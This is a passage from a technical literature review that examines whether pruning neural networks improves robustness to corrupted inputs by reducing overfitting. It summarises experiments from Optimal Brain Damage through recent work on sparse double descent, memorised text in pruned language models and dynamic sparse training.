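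Ahia and colleagues found that pruning a translation model during training reduces overfitting by stopping the model from memorising rare sentences, whereas rank reduction brought out rare facts that a model had already learned. Rank reduction cannot work by limiting what the model learns, because no training follows it.

Sharma and colleagues also tried ordinary magnitude pruning on single matrices in GPT-J. Pruning the later layers raised accuracy on the factual questions by a similar amount. This suggests that removing small components can help whether they are weights or singular values. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether magnitude pruning would also make the model more robust to rewording.

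### Larger language models

Newer work on large models has mostly studied pruning and altered text separately. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and changes in spacing lower the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. The commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models with public weights. The dense model that a pruned large model is compared with is therefore already sensitive to these changes.

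A study of pruned large models under altered text would need to test more than multiple-choice questions. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed layers from the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on unaltered text. Removing eight attention layers left its average on multiple-choice tasks almost unchanged (69.3 before and 69.8 after), but its average on tasks that require writing an answer fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Removing eight feed-forward layers instead lowered the averages to 64.3 and 0.8.

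He and colleagues trace the difference between multiple-choice and text-generation results to the model's last step, which converts a score for each token into a probability. Suppose two candidate words have scores of 10 and 9.5, and pruning swaps them. The two lists of scores are still almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the first word's probability falls from 62% to 38%, making the second word more likely. A multiple-choice test compares only a few options once, whereas a model generating text selects from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each selection becomes part of the next input.

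When a pruned model writes a long answer, each wrong word it produces becomes part of the input for the words that follow. If pruning added a 1% chance of a wrong word at each step, a 200-word answer would contain at least one such error 87% of the time. A typing error in the prompt would add to these errors, so a pruned model that handles altered multiple-choice questions well could still fail when it has to write out an answer.

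## The overfitting explanation and its direct tests

Many researchers expect pruning to improve robustness by reducing overfitting. They argue that a dense network has more parameters than it needs, uses the spare ones to memorise its training data, and so becomes fragile. The idea that pruning reduces overfitting is older than deep learning and began as a claim about accuracy on clean data. Jordao and Pedrini, and Tian and colleagues, offered versions of the robustness argument without measuring overfitting in their own networks. Ahia and colleagues found that when training data was scarce, pruned translation models memorised far less than dense ones and did better on unfamiliar text.

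### Origins of the claim

Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out the argument in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They wrote that, for a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights generalises poorly and one with too few cannot represent the data. They proposed minimising the training error plus a measure of the network's complexity. Their measure was the number of nonzero parameters, which they admitted was inexact. Deleting a weight that barely affects the training error therefore lowers the total.

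Their main experiment used a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 parameters and about 9,300 training examples. After retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in error on either the training set or the test set, so pruning did not reduce overfitting. An older digit network with 10,000 parameters gave clearer evidence that pruning could reduce it. When they removed a whole layer and halved the parameters, the squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only by 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified fewer test digits.

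Hassibi and Stork put the claim more strongly in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon. They wrote that a network will overfit and generalise poorly unless weights are removed. They viewed a trained network as a mixture of signal and noise and hoped that pruning would delete the weights that had learned the noise. Their method accounts for interactions between weights, which Optimal Brain Damage ignores, and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion.

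On three small logic puzzles, the MONK's problems, they removed between 62% and 90% of the weights without changing test accuracy. Test accuracy was already 100% on two of the puzzles. On the third it was 97.2%, higher than the training accuracy of 93.4%, so the network showed no overfitting for pruning to reduce. Their best evidence came from NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English. Pruning it from 5,546 weights to 1,560 lowered its test error by 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. But they also retrained it partway through, which may have produced some of the gain.

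In a follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues limited the principle to models that fit the training data equally well. Of two such models, the one with fewer parameters should do better on test data. This condition matters because pruning and retraining usually change how well a network fits its training data.

Han and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning in 2015, crediting a gain in accuracy to "pruning finding the right capacity of the network and hence reducing overfitting". Jin, Carbin and colleagues quote this passage in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) and point out that it leaves "capacity" undefined. They tested the version of this explanation in which capacity means the number of weights, and named it the size-reduction hypothesis.

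### Three claims that must all hold

To explain robustness, the overfitting account needs three separate claims to be true, and each one makes its own predictions.

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The dense model overfits | Training accuracy is well above test accuracy, and preventing memorisation raises test accuracy |
| Pruning reduces this overfitting | The gap narrows and test accuracy rises. If the cause is the loss of parameters, a smaller dense network gains as well, and a dense network that merely trains for longer does not |
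| Less overfitting raises perturbed accuracy | Networks with smaller gaps do better on altered inputs, whether the gap narrowed through pruning, weight decay or shorter training |

A narrower gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself show that pruning improves accuracy on new images. If a dense network scores 100% on its training images and 94% on new ones, and its pruned version scores 96% and 93%, the gap has halved from 6 points to 3. But it is smaller only because the pruned network fits the training data less well, and that network classifies fewer new images correctly.

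### Why large networks weaken the argument

The early argument concerned networks that were small for their data. Le Cun and colleagues used a network with one parameter for every 3.6 training examples, whereas ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, or about 223 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In practice, larger networks usually do better on new data, even when they fit the training set almost perfectly. This conflicts with the classical bias–variance trade-off, which implies that a network this large should overfit badly and improve when it shrinks.

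As a dense network grows, its test error first falls, then rises, and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit every training example.

Curve fitting shows why that size is the worst. Only one polynomial of degree nine passes through ten points, and if the points are noisy, it may swing wildly between them. Many polynomials of higher degree pass through the same points, and a fitting method that prefers small coefficients will choose a smooth one.

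A gap between training and test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a modern network has too many parameters, since a larger network might have higher test accuracy. Pruning moves the network back towards the threshold, so the theory predicts that it will reduce test accuracy. Yet on clean test data, pruned networks often match or beat the dense networks they came from. Jin and colleagues tried to explain this contradiction.

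### Which training examples a pruned network fits better

Jin and colleagues used iterative magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round. They pruned LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and ran each experiment three times. They set aside some training images to find the sparsity at which each network did best.

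Their main question was which training examples the pruned network fits better or worse than the dense one. They grouped the examples by a score called EL2N (error L2 norm), which estimates how strongly an example influences what the network learns. To compute it, they trained ten copies of the network for a short time and measured the distance between each copy's predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

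EL2N(x, y) = average of ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For a picture labelled "cat" in a three-class task, the distance is 0.12 if the network predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, with "cat" first, and 1.21 if it predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. High-scoring examples are those the network still gets wrong early in training, and they produce large weight updates. Some are unusual but useful pictures, and others are mislabelled.

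Jin and colleagues split the training set into 20 groups by score and subtracted the dense network's average loss on each group from the pruned network's. A regulariser should raise training loss, because it stops the network from fitting everything. But at the sparsity with the best accuracy, the pruned network's training loss was as low as the dense network's or lower in every group. The change in loss was 3.5 to 71 times as large for the top fifth of scores as for the rest.

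To check whether these examples mattered, they removed the fifth of the training set whose loss pruning had improved most and trained a dense network on the rest. On four of the five datasets and networks, its test error was 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than after removing a random fifth. Pruning had therefore helped the network learn examples that are useful for generalization.

The results resembled regularisation only at high sparsity on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 at 83% sparsity and VGG-16 at 99% had a higher training loss than their dense versions but a slightly lower test error. Their loss rose most on high-scoring examples. Jin and colleagues found that most of the training images that pruned networks fit worst were atypical, and a few had wrong or doubtful labels, such as a handwritten 5 labelled "3" and a wild boar labelled "tusker".

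### Wrong labels

Those images suggested that pruning might help by preventing a network from learning bad labels. Ordinary datasets contain few bad labels, so Jin and colleagues added more, replacing the labels of 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images with random wrong ones (5%, 10% or 15% for LeNet, and only 15% for ResNet-50). The best pruned network beat the dense one in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and noise level and matched it in the other two.

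VGG-16 gained the most. Jin and colleagues report that pruning improved its test accuracy by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points at the three noise levels. Their tables give slightly different error rates for the pruned network at 60% noise, so the gain at that level is between 35 and 37 points.

With 15% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 memorised the errors. Its average training loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06, which corresponds to giving the wrong label a probability of about 94%. The best pruned network had a loss of 3.28 on these images, or a probability of about 4%. Its loss on correctly labelled images was also higher than the dense network's, but only by 0.31 to 0.03, or a probability of 73% compared with 97%. The dense model clearly overfits here, and pruning reduces the overfitting.

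ResNet-50 behaved differently on ImageNet. With 15% wrong labels, the dense network's loss on the mislabelled images was 7.53. Guessing evenly among the 1,000 classes would give 6.91, so the network had not memorised the errors. Pruning lowered its test error by only 0.3 points. Whether a dense model overfits depends on the network, the dataset and the length of training. If memorisation made dense networks fragile, pruning should improve robustness more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and the corruption studies roughly follow that pattern. But a network with only ten classes to separate can also lose more of its weights without harm, which would produce the same pattern even if overfitting played no role.

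A further experiment suggests that wrong labels, rather than the number of parameters, do the damage. Jin and colleagues kept only the training images that the pruned network classified correctly, which removed most of the wrong labels, and trained a full dense network on them. When 60% of the original labels were wrong, the dense VGG-16 had a test error of 17.8%, against 25.5% for the pruned network.

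### More training or fewer weights

Iterative pruning removes weights from the network and also trains it for much longer. Pruning VGG-16 to about 1% of its weights takes 20 rounds of 150 epochs each after 160 epochs of initial training, for a total of 3,160 epochs. Jin and colleagues ran two controls to separate the two effects.

The first control was a dense network trained for as many epochs as the pruned one, with the same repeated learning-rate schedule. For the second control, Jin and colleagues trained a series of narrower dense networks for the normal time, each 80% as wide as the one before. The table gives test error.

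| Network | No wrong labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, dense | 6.6% | 17.5% | 31.5% | 62.7% |
| VGG-16, dense, longer training | 6.0% | 16.0% | 28.2% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16, narrower dense | 6.7% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| VGG-16, pruned | 5.9% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-20, dense | 8.2% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-20, dense, longer training | 7.6% | 13.5% | 18.4% | 39.9% |
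| ResNet-20, narrower dense | 8.4% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-20, pruned | 7.7% | 13.0% | 16.0% | 25.4% |

On clean labels, longer training alone matched or beat pruning with learning-rate rewinding on all five datasets and networks, while narrower networks gained almost nothing. The size-reduction hypothesis predicts the opposite. With wrong labels, dense networks trained for longer did worse than pruned ones in 9 of the 13 combinations, by up to 34 points, and narrower networks achieved most of the improvement that pruning did. Jin and colleagues conclude that the extra epochs in pruning improve training and the removal of weights adds regularisation.

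A weakness of the comparison with narrower networks is that they trained for the normal time while the pruned networks trained for longer. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated it with networks pruned in a single step, giving both kinds the same training. With wrong labels, test error was again similar. They also compared which tenth of the training examples changed most in loss under each method. With wrong labels, the overlap between the two sets (the number of shared examples divided by the number in at least one set) was between 0.11 and 0.74, while two random tenths would give about 0.05. The examples that narrowing and pruning stop a network from fitting are therefore largely the same.

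Their text and table are inconsistent for ResNet-50. In the text, pruning has a small advantage over the narrower networks, but in the table, the narrower network is ahead by 1.4 points with 15% wrong labels.

Which weights are removed seems to matter less than how many. Random pruning beat magnitude pruning in 9 of the 13 combinations with wrong labels, though it did worse for VGG-16. This fits the idea that pruning regularises a network by reducing its capacity, rather than by removing the particular weights that had memorised errors.

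Some of the robustness gain that Diffenderfer and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C may come from extra training. They also used repeated pruning with rewinding on clean labels, and in that setting Jin and colleagues could reproduce the gain in clean accuracy by training the dense network for longer.

### When moderate pruning makes overfitting worse

Jin and colleagues reported a network's best sparsity, but test accuracy can fall before pruning reaches that point. A study by He and colleagues measured accuracy across the whole range of sparsities with 20%, 40% and 80% wrong labels. They removed 20% of the remaining weights per round and usually rewound the rest to near their starting values. Test accuracy fell, rose and fell again as sparsity increased. They call this curve sparse double descent and divide it into four phases.

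| Phase | Fit to the training data | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|
| Light (low sparsity) | About the same as the dense network | About the same as the dense network |
| Critical | Still high, about to drop | Falls to a low point, then starts to recover |
| Sweet (usually above 90% sparsity) | Lower, as the network stops fitting wrong labels | Rises, often well above the dense network |
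| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

The critical phase lies around the interpolation threshold. In the light phase, the network has more weights than it needs to fit the wrong labels, so it can fit them without much damage to its other predictions. In the critical phase, it has barely enough, and fitting each wrong label probably distorts its predictions on nearby images, much as the degree-nine polynomial swings between its points. When pruned further, it can no longer fit the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels were wrong and a network learned only the correct ones, its training accuracy would be about 80% and its test accuracy would improve.

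Jin and colleagues found signs of the same effect in the training losses. Lightly pruned ResNet-20s, which kept more than a tenth of their weights, fit the mislabelled images slightly better than the dense network did. The improved training that helps on clean labels can therefore also help a network memorise wrong labels.

The curve appeared under magnitude, gradient-based and even random pruning, so a poor choice of weights cannot be its only cause. It also appeared under fine-tuning, learning-rate rewinding and retraining from scratch. With more wrong labels, the critical phase moved to lower sparsities, since memorising more errors takes more weights. The sweet phase moved to higher sparsities. Two studies of the same network could therefore reach opposite conclusions about overfitting if one stopped at a moderate sparsity and the other went beyond 90%.

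He and colleagues looked for a cause in the learning distance, the straight-line distance between a network's starting weights and its final ones:

D = ‖w_initial − w_final‖₂

Earlier work had suggested that a network must move far from its initial weights to memorise wrong labels. On MNIST, the distance between the initial and final weights, counting pruned weights as zero, peaked near the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest and then fell as accuracy recovered. The peak was much less distinct on CIFAR, and He et al. suggest that rescaling may hide it. In a network with ordinary ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the distance but not the predictions. The evidence is a correlation, and He et al. call a proof an open question. They also tested whether the flatness of the loss explains the accuracy curve and concluded that it does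 not.

Two findings limit how far the result extends to ordinary training. The curve did not appear without wrong labels, perhaps because the critical phase is narrow and the usual variation between runs hides it. It also largely disappeared when He and colleagues used each network's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Best accuracy mostly rose from the light phase into the early sweet phase, with a slight dip between them. Stopping early therefore avoids much of the overfitting in the critical phase, although pruning still raised the best accuracy.

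### Sparse attention and regularisation

Researchers often use the word "regularisation" with much less support. In *Crisp Attention*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A transformer computes a score for every pair of tokens and turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one. Gandhi and Gandhi discarded scores below a threshold before converting the rest to weights. For example, if one token's scores for five others are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the two largest weights are normally 64% and 23%. If only the top two scores pass the threshold, their weights become 73% and 27%, and the others become zero.

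The dense model reached 90.62% accuracy on the SST-2 validation set, and models that discarded 60% or 80% of the scores reached between 91.23% and 91.59%. The validation set has 872 sentences, so the largest gain, 0.97 points, is about eight sentences. Gandhi and Gandhi report no repeated runs, and two training runs of the same model can easily differ by that much.

Gandhi and Gandhi attribute the gain to regularisation because the sparse models had a lower validation loss while all the models fit the training data well. This is relevant evidence, but validation loss also falls when a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers, even if what it has memorised stays the same. A comparison with stronger dropout or shorter training would have helped show whether the dense model was overfitting. They also describe the sparse models' features as more robust, but they tested the models only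 on unaltered sentences.

Their method chooses which scores to discard separately for each input, so a connection dropped in one sentence can return in the next. Because it deletes no parameters, it is not pruning in the usual sense. Even a real regularising effect would therefore be weak evidence about what permanently removing weights does.

### Memorised text after removing attention heads

Language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, which makes this kind of memorisation easy to count. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested whether removing attention heads reduces it. They used GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduced the next k exactly, for k = 16, 32 and 50.

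To choose which heads to remove, they gave each head an on–off switch and froze all the model's weights. They then trained the switches to minimise

max(0, L_switched − L_original) + λ · Σ σ(α)

Each α is the learned setting of one switch, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is positive only if the model predicts text worse than before, and the second adds a small penalty for every head left on. The objective has no term for memorised text. The table shows the results for switches trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with k = 32. The results for random removal are averages over five random choices of the same number of heads.

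| Model | Version | Heads left | Perplexity on WikiText | Sequences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Dense | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | Selected heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | Random heads removed | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Dense | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Selected heads removed | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Random heads removed | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |

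Across the three models, the three values of k and two sets of text for training the switches, removing the selected heads cut the number of reproduced sequences by 44% to 94%. Prediction on the text type used to choose the heads stayed about the same or improved. Random removal cut the count by similar amounts but ruined the models, and a model that can barely predict text will naturally fail to recite it. (The random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL are identical in the tables for the two sets of text, although the number of heads removed differs, so one set may be a copying error.)

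The study shows that pruning can suppress recitation without retraining, which rules out extra training as the cause. It does not show that the models forgot the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that the remaining weights are unchanged and that longer prompts or other sampling methods might still recover it.

The exact-match test also exaggerates the change. A model that picks each memorised token correctly 99% of the time completes 32 in a row about 72% of the time, but at 90% per token it succeeds only 3% of the time. A modest loss of confidence can therefore remove almost all of the exact copies, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the pruned models were less confident. Pruning GPT-2-XL reduced the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

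The choice of sequences adds another bias. The test set contained only sequences that the dense model reproduced, so the count started at its maximum and pruning could only lower it. The test would miss any sequence that only the pruned model could reproduce.

Recitation is also only one form of overfitting. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not compare the models' loss on training text with their loss on similar new text. They did not alter any prompts either, so they did not test whether models that rely on exact recall fail when one word of the prompt changes. Such failures would link memorisation to robustness.

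### From memorisation to altered inputs

Jin et al. and He et al. measured accuracy only on clean test images, so their results cannot show whether less overfitting makes a network more robust. This is easy to miss because "noise" can mean either wrong labels or damaged images. A network that ignores wrong labels will be better at telling cats from dogs in clean images, but it may or may not recognize blurred cats. Goodfellow et al. found that dropout gave no significant protection against adversarial examples, which is one reason to doubt that reducing overfitting also helps with perturbed images.

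The most direct test would measure training accuracy, clean test accuracy and perturbed accuracy in the same dense and pruned models. It would also include dense models that overfit less because of other methods, such as weight decay or early stopping. Published studies of this kind seem to be rare.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) comes close to a direct test on a very small scale. Kumar trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9, and pruned them without retraining. The F1 score sometimes rose slightly at moderate to high sparsity, which Kumar interprets as a regularising effect of pruning. However, Kumar also reported no signs of overfitting at the learning rate used for these networks.

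Kumar tested robustness only on dense networks of different sizes. With part of each image blacked out, the mean F1 score for telling 4 from 9 was 0.847 with 24 hidden units, 0.860 with 48 and 0.862 with 64. The largest network also did better than the smallest at every level of Gaussian noise. Larger networks were thus more robust here, the opposite of what one would expect if spare capacity made networks fragile. This is weak evidence about pruning itself, because Kumar did not test the pruned networks on altered images.

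*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) provides recent evidence from larger networks. A lottery ticket is a sparse subnetwork that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained on its own, usually from the same starting weights. Kim found the tickets by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the smallest weights in one step, and retraining the rest from their original values.

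| Sparsity | Clean test images | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 94.6% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 94.6% | 65.9% |
| 80% | 94.5% | 64.1% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 62.9% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 61.5% |

At 80% sparsity, the pruned network was within 0.2 points of the dense one on clean images but lost 1.6 points on corrupted ones. A larger comparison at the same sparsity covered eight ways of making the network sparse, including repeated magnitude pruning and random masks. All eight scored 0.6 to 5.1 points below the dense network on corrupted images.

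Kim also measured the success of membership inference attacks, in which an attacker uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training set. The guesses tend to improve as the network overfits. Kim combined the attacker's success with up to 14 other measures, such as calibration and accuracy on the worst class, into a single distance from the dense network. That distance reflects how much a pruned network's behaviour changed but not whether its overfitting rose or fell. If overfitting fell, these networks' loss of robustness is evidence that less overfitting does not guarantee robustness to corruption. If it did not fall, pruning did not act as a regulariser, and the loss of robustness does not show whether regularisation would have helped.

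## Fewer parameters or sparser connections

Pruning leaves a network with fewer parameters and each unit with fewer connections. Either change could affect robustness. Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of having fewer parameters by training narrower dense networks. To isolate the effect of sparser connections, researchers make a network wider or deeper as they make it sparser, keeping the number of parameters the same.

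### Widening a network without adding weights

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020, *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*) used this control to test whether wide networks do well because of their width or their extra weights. One of their networks takes 784-pixel MNIST digits as input and has one hidden layer and ten outputs. With n hidden units it has 784n + 10n = 794n weights, so five units give 3,970. A network with 80 hidden units would have 63,520 weights if fully connected, but a random mask, fixed throughout training, keeps one in 16 and brings the number back to 3,970. With the number of weights fixed at 3,970, accuracy was highest with about 80 to 160 hidden units.

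They repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet photographs. The width is the number of channels in the first layer, and the other layers widen in proportion.

| Width | 64 | 90 | 128 | 181 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: weights (millions) | 11.7 | 22.8 | 45.7 | 90.7 | 180.6 |
| Dense: accuracy | 68.03% | 69.11% | 70.22% | 70.91% | 71.89% |
| 11.7 million weights: sparsity | 0% | 49% | 74% | 87% | 94% |
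| 11.7 million weights: accuracy | 68.03% | 69.56% | 70.02% | 70.66% | 70.53% |

Widening the network from 64 to 181 channels raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the same number of weights, and by 2.9 points with nearly eight times as many weights. Most of the benefit of a bigger network therefore came from its width. The gain stopped at the point where the sparse network began to fit its training data less well.

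### Robustness at a fixed size

Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, applied the same control to corrupted and adversarial images. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer, VGG11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They widened the fully connected network from 128 hidden units to as many as 32,768, where the mask kept one weight in 256. VGG11 and ResNet-18 started with 16 channels in the first layer instead of the usual 64, which left room to widen them. In separate experiments, the researchers added layers instead of widening the networks.

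On corrupted versions of all three datasets, accuracy rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsity. On individual corruptions, including fog, motion blur and shot noise, sparse networks matched or beat the dense ones until clean accuracy also declined. Accuracy under FGSM, PGD and two other multi-step attacks rose and fell in the same way. Timpl and colleagues report these results as curves and do not state the attack budgets, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

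The researchers attribute the fall in robustness at extreme sparsity to layers with too few connections to train well. Deeper VGG networks failed to converge with about a tenth of their weights left, while ResNets did better because their skip connections carry signals past each block. When the researchers instead chose the mask after training, by removing the smallest weights from wide dense networks without retraining, robustness began to fall at a lower sparsity.

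Timpl and colleagues conclude that ordinary pruning reduces robustness because it reduces capacity, defined as the number of parameters, and that sparse connections do no harm. This conflicts with the idea that pruning improves robustness by removing capacity. If spare parameters made a network fragile, making it sparser without removing parameters should not improve its robustness, but in these experiments it did.

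Recent results from ordinary pruning, which does reduce the parameter count, fit their conclusion. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares four pruning methods at 80% and 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The pruned networks scored below the dense one in all 16 comparisons. At 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10-C, the best method scored 77.8% against the dense network's 78.2%, a gap within the variation between runs. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100-C, it scored 2.2 points below the dense network.

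The fixed-size control has its own weakness, because it changes the network's width as well as the sparsity of its connections. Golubeva and colleagues found that width raises clean accuracy, so some of the gain on corrupted images may come from the network being a better classifier overall. A wide sparse network that outperforms a narrow dense one could still do worse than a dense network of the same width, which is the comparison most pruning studies make.

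The starting networks were also small. A ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width has about a sixteenth of the usual weights, so it has fewer to spare for memorisation. The experiments show that a small network can become more robust without losing parameters, but they are weaker evidence about large networks that badly overfit. The number of parameters is also not a full measure of capacity, since a wider network can represent functions that a narrower one with the same number of weights cannot.

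### A geometric argument for sparsity

Why might sparse connections help at all? Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, start from the idea that a unit compares its weights with the activity it receives and responds when enough of the two line up. Suppose both are lists of n zeros and ones, with w ones in the weights and a ones in the input, and the unit responds if at least θ of the ones coincide. A random input then triggers it with probability

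P = Σ C(w, b) · C(n − w, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to w

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n.

When w = a = 4 and θ = 2, the unit still responds after noise erases half of its pattern. A random input triggers it 16% of the time with lists of length 20, but only 0.18% of the time with lists of length 200. If half of the input's entries are ones, however, it responds about 70% of the time at both lengths. Sparse activity in a wide layer therefore lets a unit accept badly damaged versions of its pattern with few false alarms. Simulations with real-valued weights and inputs gave a similar result, provided the two were on a similar scale.

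The argument requires many units, with few active at once. Pruning weights does not directly add units or reduce how many are active. Ahmad and Scheinkman built networks with sparse connections and sparse activity. Each hidden unit connects to a random subset of the layer below, and only the k most active units in a layer pass on their output. Units that have rarely been selected get a boost in later selections, which spreads activity across the layer. The convolutional filters kept all their weights.

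They tested the networks on MNIST digits at 11 noise levels, with 0% to 50% of the pixels set to nearly white. The noise score is the number of correct answers across all levels, out of 110,000.

| Hidden-layer activity | Hidden-layer weights | Clean accuracy | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully dense network | All kept | 99.31% | 97,040 |
| Sparse | 30% kept | 99.09% | 103,764 |
| Sparse | All kept | 98.2% | 100,322 |
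| Dense | All kept | 98.89% | 102,328 |
| Dense | 30% kept | 98.92% | 70,566 |

All but the first network also had sparse activity in their convolutional layers. The last two rows differ only in the hidden layer's weights, and removing 70% of them cost almost 32,000 correct answers. With sparse activity, the same removal gained about 3,400. Sparse weights helped only in combination with sparse activity, so these results are a poor argument for pruning weights alone. (Ahmad and Scheinkman's text gives the share of weights in the last network as 0.3%, but their table gives 30%. The lower figure would make the collapse less surprising.)

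The second test used recordings of spoken digits mixed with white noise. The dense network gave 8,730 correct answers across the noise levels and the sparse network gave 11,233, though their accuracy on clean recordings was nearly equal (96.4% and 96.7%). A version with only 10% of its hidden-layer weights scored 10,752. Dropout at 50% lowered the dense network's score to 7,681, and on MNIST it gave at most modest gains. Dropout, a standard regulariser, therefore did much less for noise robustness than sparse activity did. The dense and sparse networks also differed in layer sizes and number of weights, so the comparison does not hold size fixed.

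### Connections that move during training

A random mask that never changes may leave out useful connections permanently. Dynamic sparse training avoids this by changing the mask during training. It starts with a random sparse network. At regular intervals, it removes some connections, usually those with the smallest weights, and adds the same number elsewhere. For example, a network with 1,000 active connections out of 10,000 possible ones might drop 100 and add 100 others at each update. It never has more than 1,000 active at once, but over many updates it can use most of the 10,000.

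Unlike ordinary pruning, dynamic sparse training does not need a trained dense network to start from. Its methods differ mainly in where they add connections. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) adds them at random, and RigL adds them where the loss has the largest gradient. Two other methods vary the number of connections. MEST keeps a small surplus that shrinks to zero, and GraNet starts with a denser network and adds back fewer connections than it removes.

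In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train policies, which are programs that choose actions to earn rewards, to control simulated robots. Alongside the sensor readings, they gave the policies extra inputs containing only random numbers. When 90% of the inputs to a humanoid robot were noise, standard dense networks failed to learn a decent policy. Networks with a dynamic sparse input layer moved their connections to the useful inputs during training and did about as well as dense networks without the noise. This did not test robustness to perturbed inputs, because the noise was present throughout training and did not alter the useful inputs.

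### Noise on game screens

Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) compared how well dense and sparse policies tolerate noise in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to play video games from the screen image, then added Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation between 0 and 30 on the 0–255 scale. The policies had 100%, 50% or 10% of the standard number of parameters, and each comparison at 50% or 10% was between dense and sparse policies with the same number of parameters. The smaller dense policies had narrower layers, and the sparse ones were trained with RigL or SET. The researchers tried to pick policies that played about equally well without noise.

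At low noise the policies differed little. At high noise, RigL policies with 10% of the parameters did better than dense policies of the same size in every game. With 50% of the parameters, the dense policy was the most robust in Qbert, but the sparse ones did better in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. SET was usually less robust than RigL, though not in Pong at 50%.

Graesser and colleagues also found that smaller policies generally withstood heavy noise better than larger ones. This supports the view that removing capacity helps and conflicts with the account of Timpl and colleagues. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since a policy generates its own training data and can overfit to data from early in training. But the researchers did not measure overfitting in this test and call the analysis preliminary. The evidence that sparse connections help is somewhat stronger, because sparse policies beat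 dense ones of equal size in most comparisons.

### Dynamic sparse training on corrupted images

In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim for dynamic sparse training. They propose that at low sparsity, about 10% to 50%, it makes networks more robust to image corruption than dense training does. They tested nine combinations of network and dataset, always training on clean data. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images or video for six of these combinations.

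| Test set and network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% | 73.47% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% | 52.56% | 51.78% |
| TinyImageNet-C, EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42% | 16.46% | 16.50% | 15.82% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.70% | 38.64% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet-C, DeiT (a vision transformer) | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73% | 55.15% | 54.94% |
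| Corrupted UCF101 video, I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00% | 56.30% | 55.21% |

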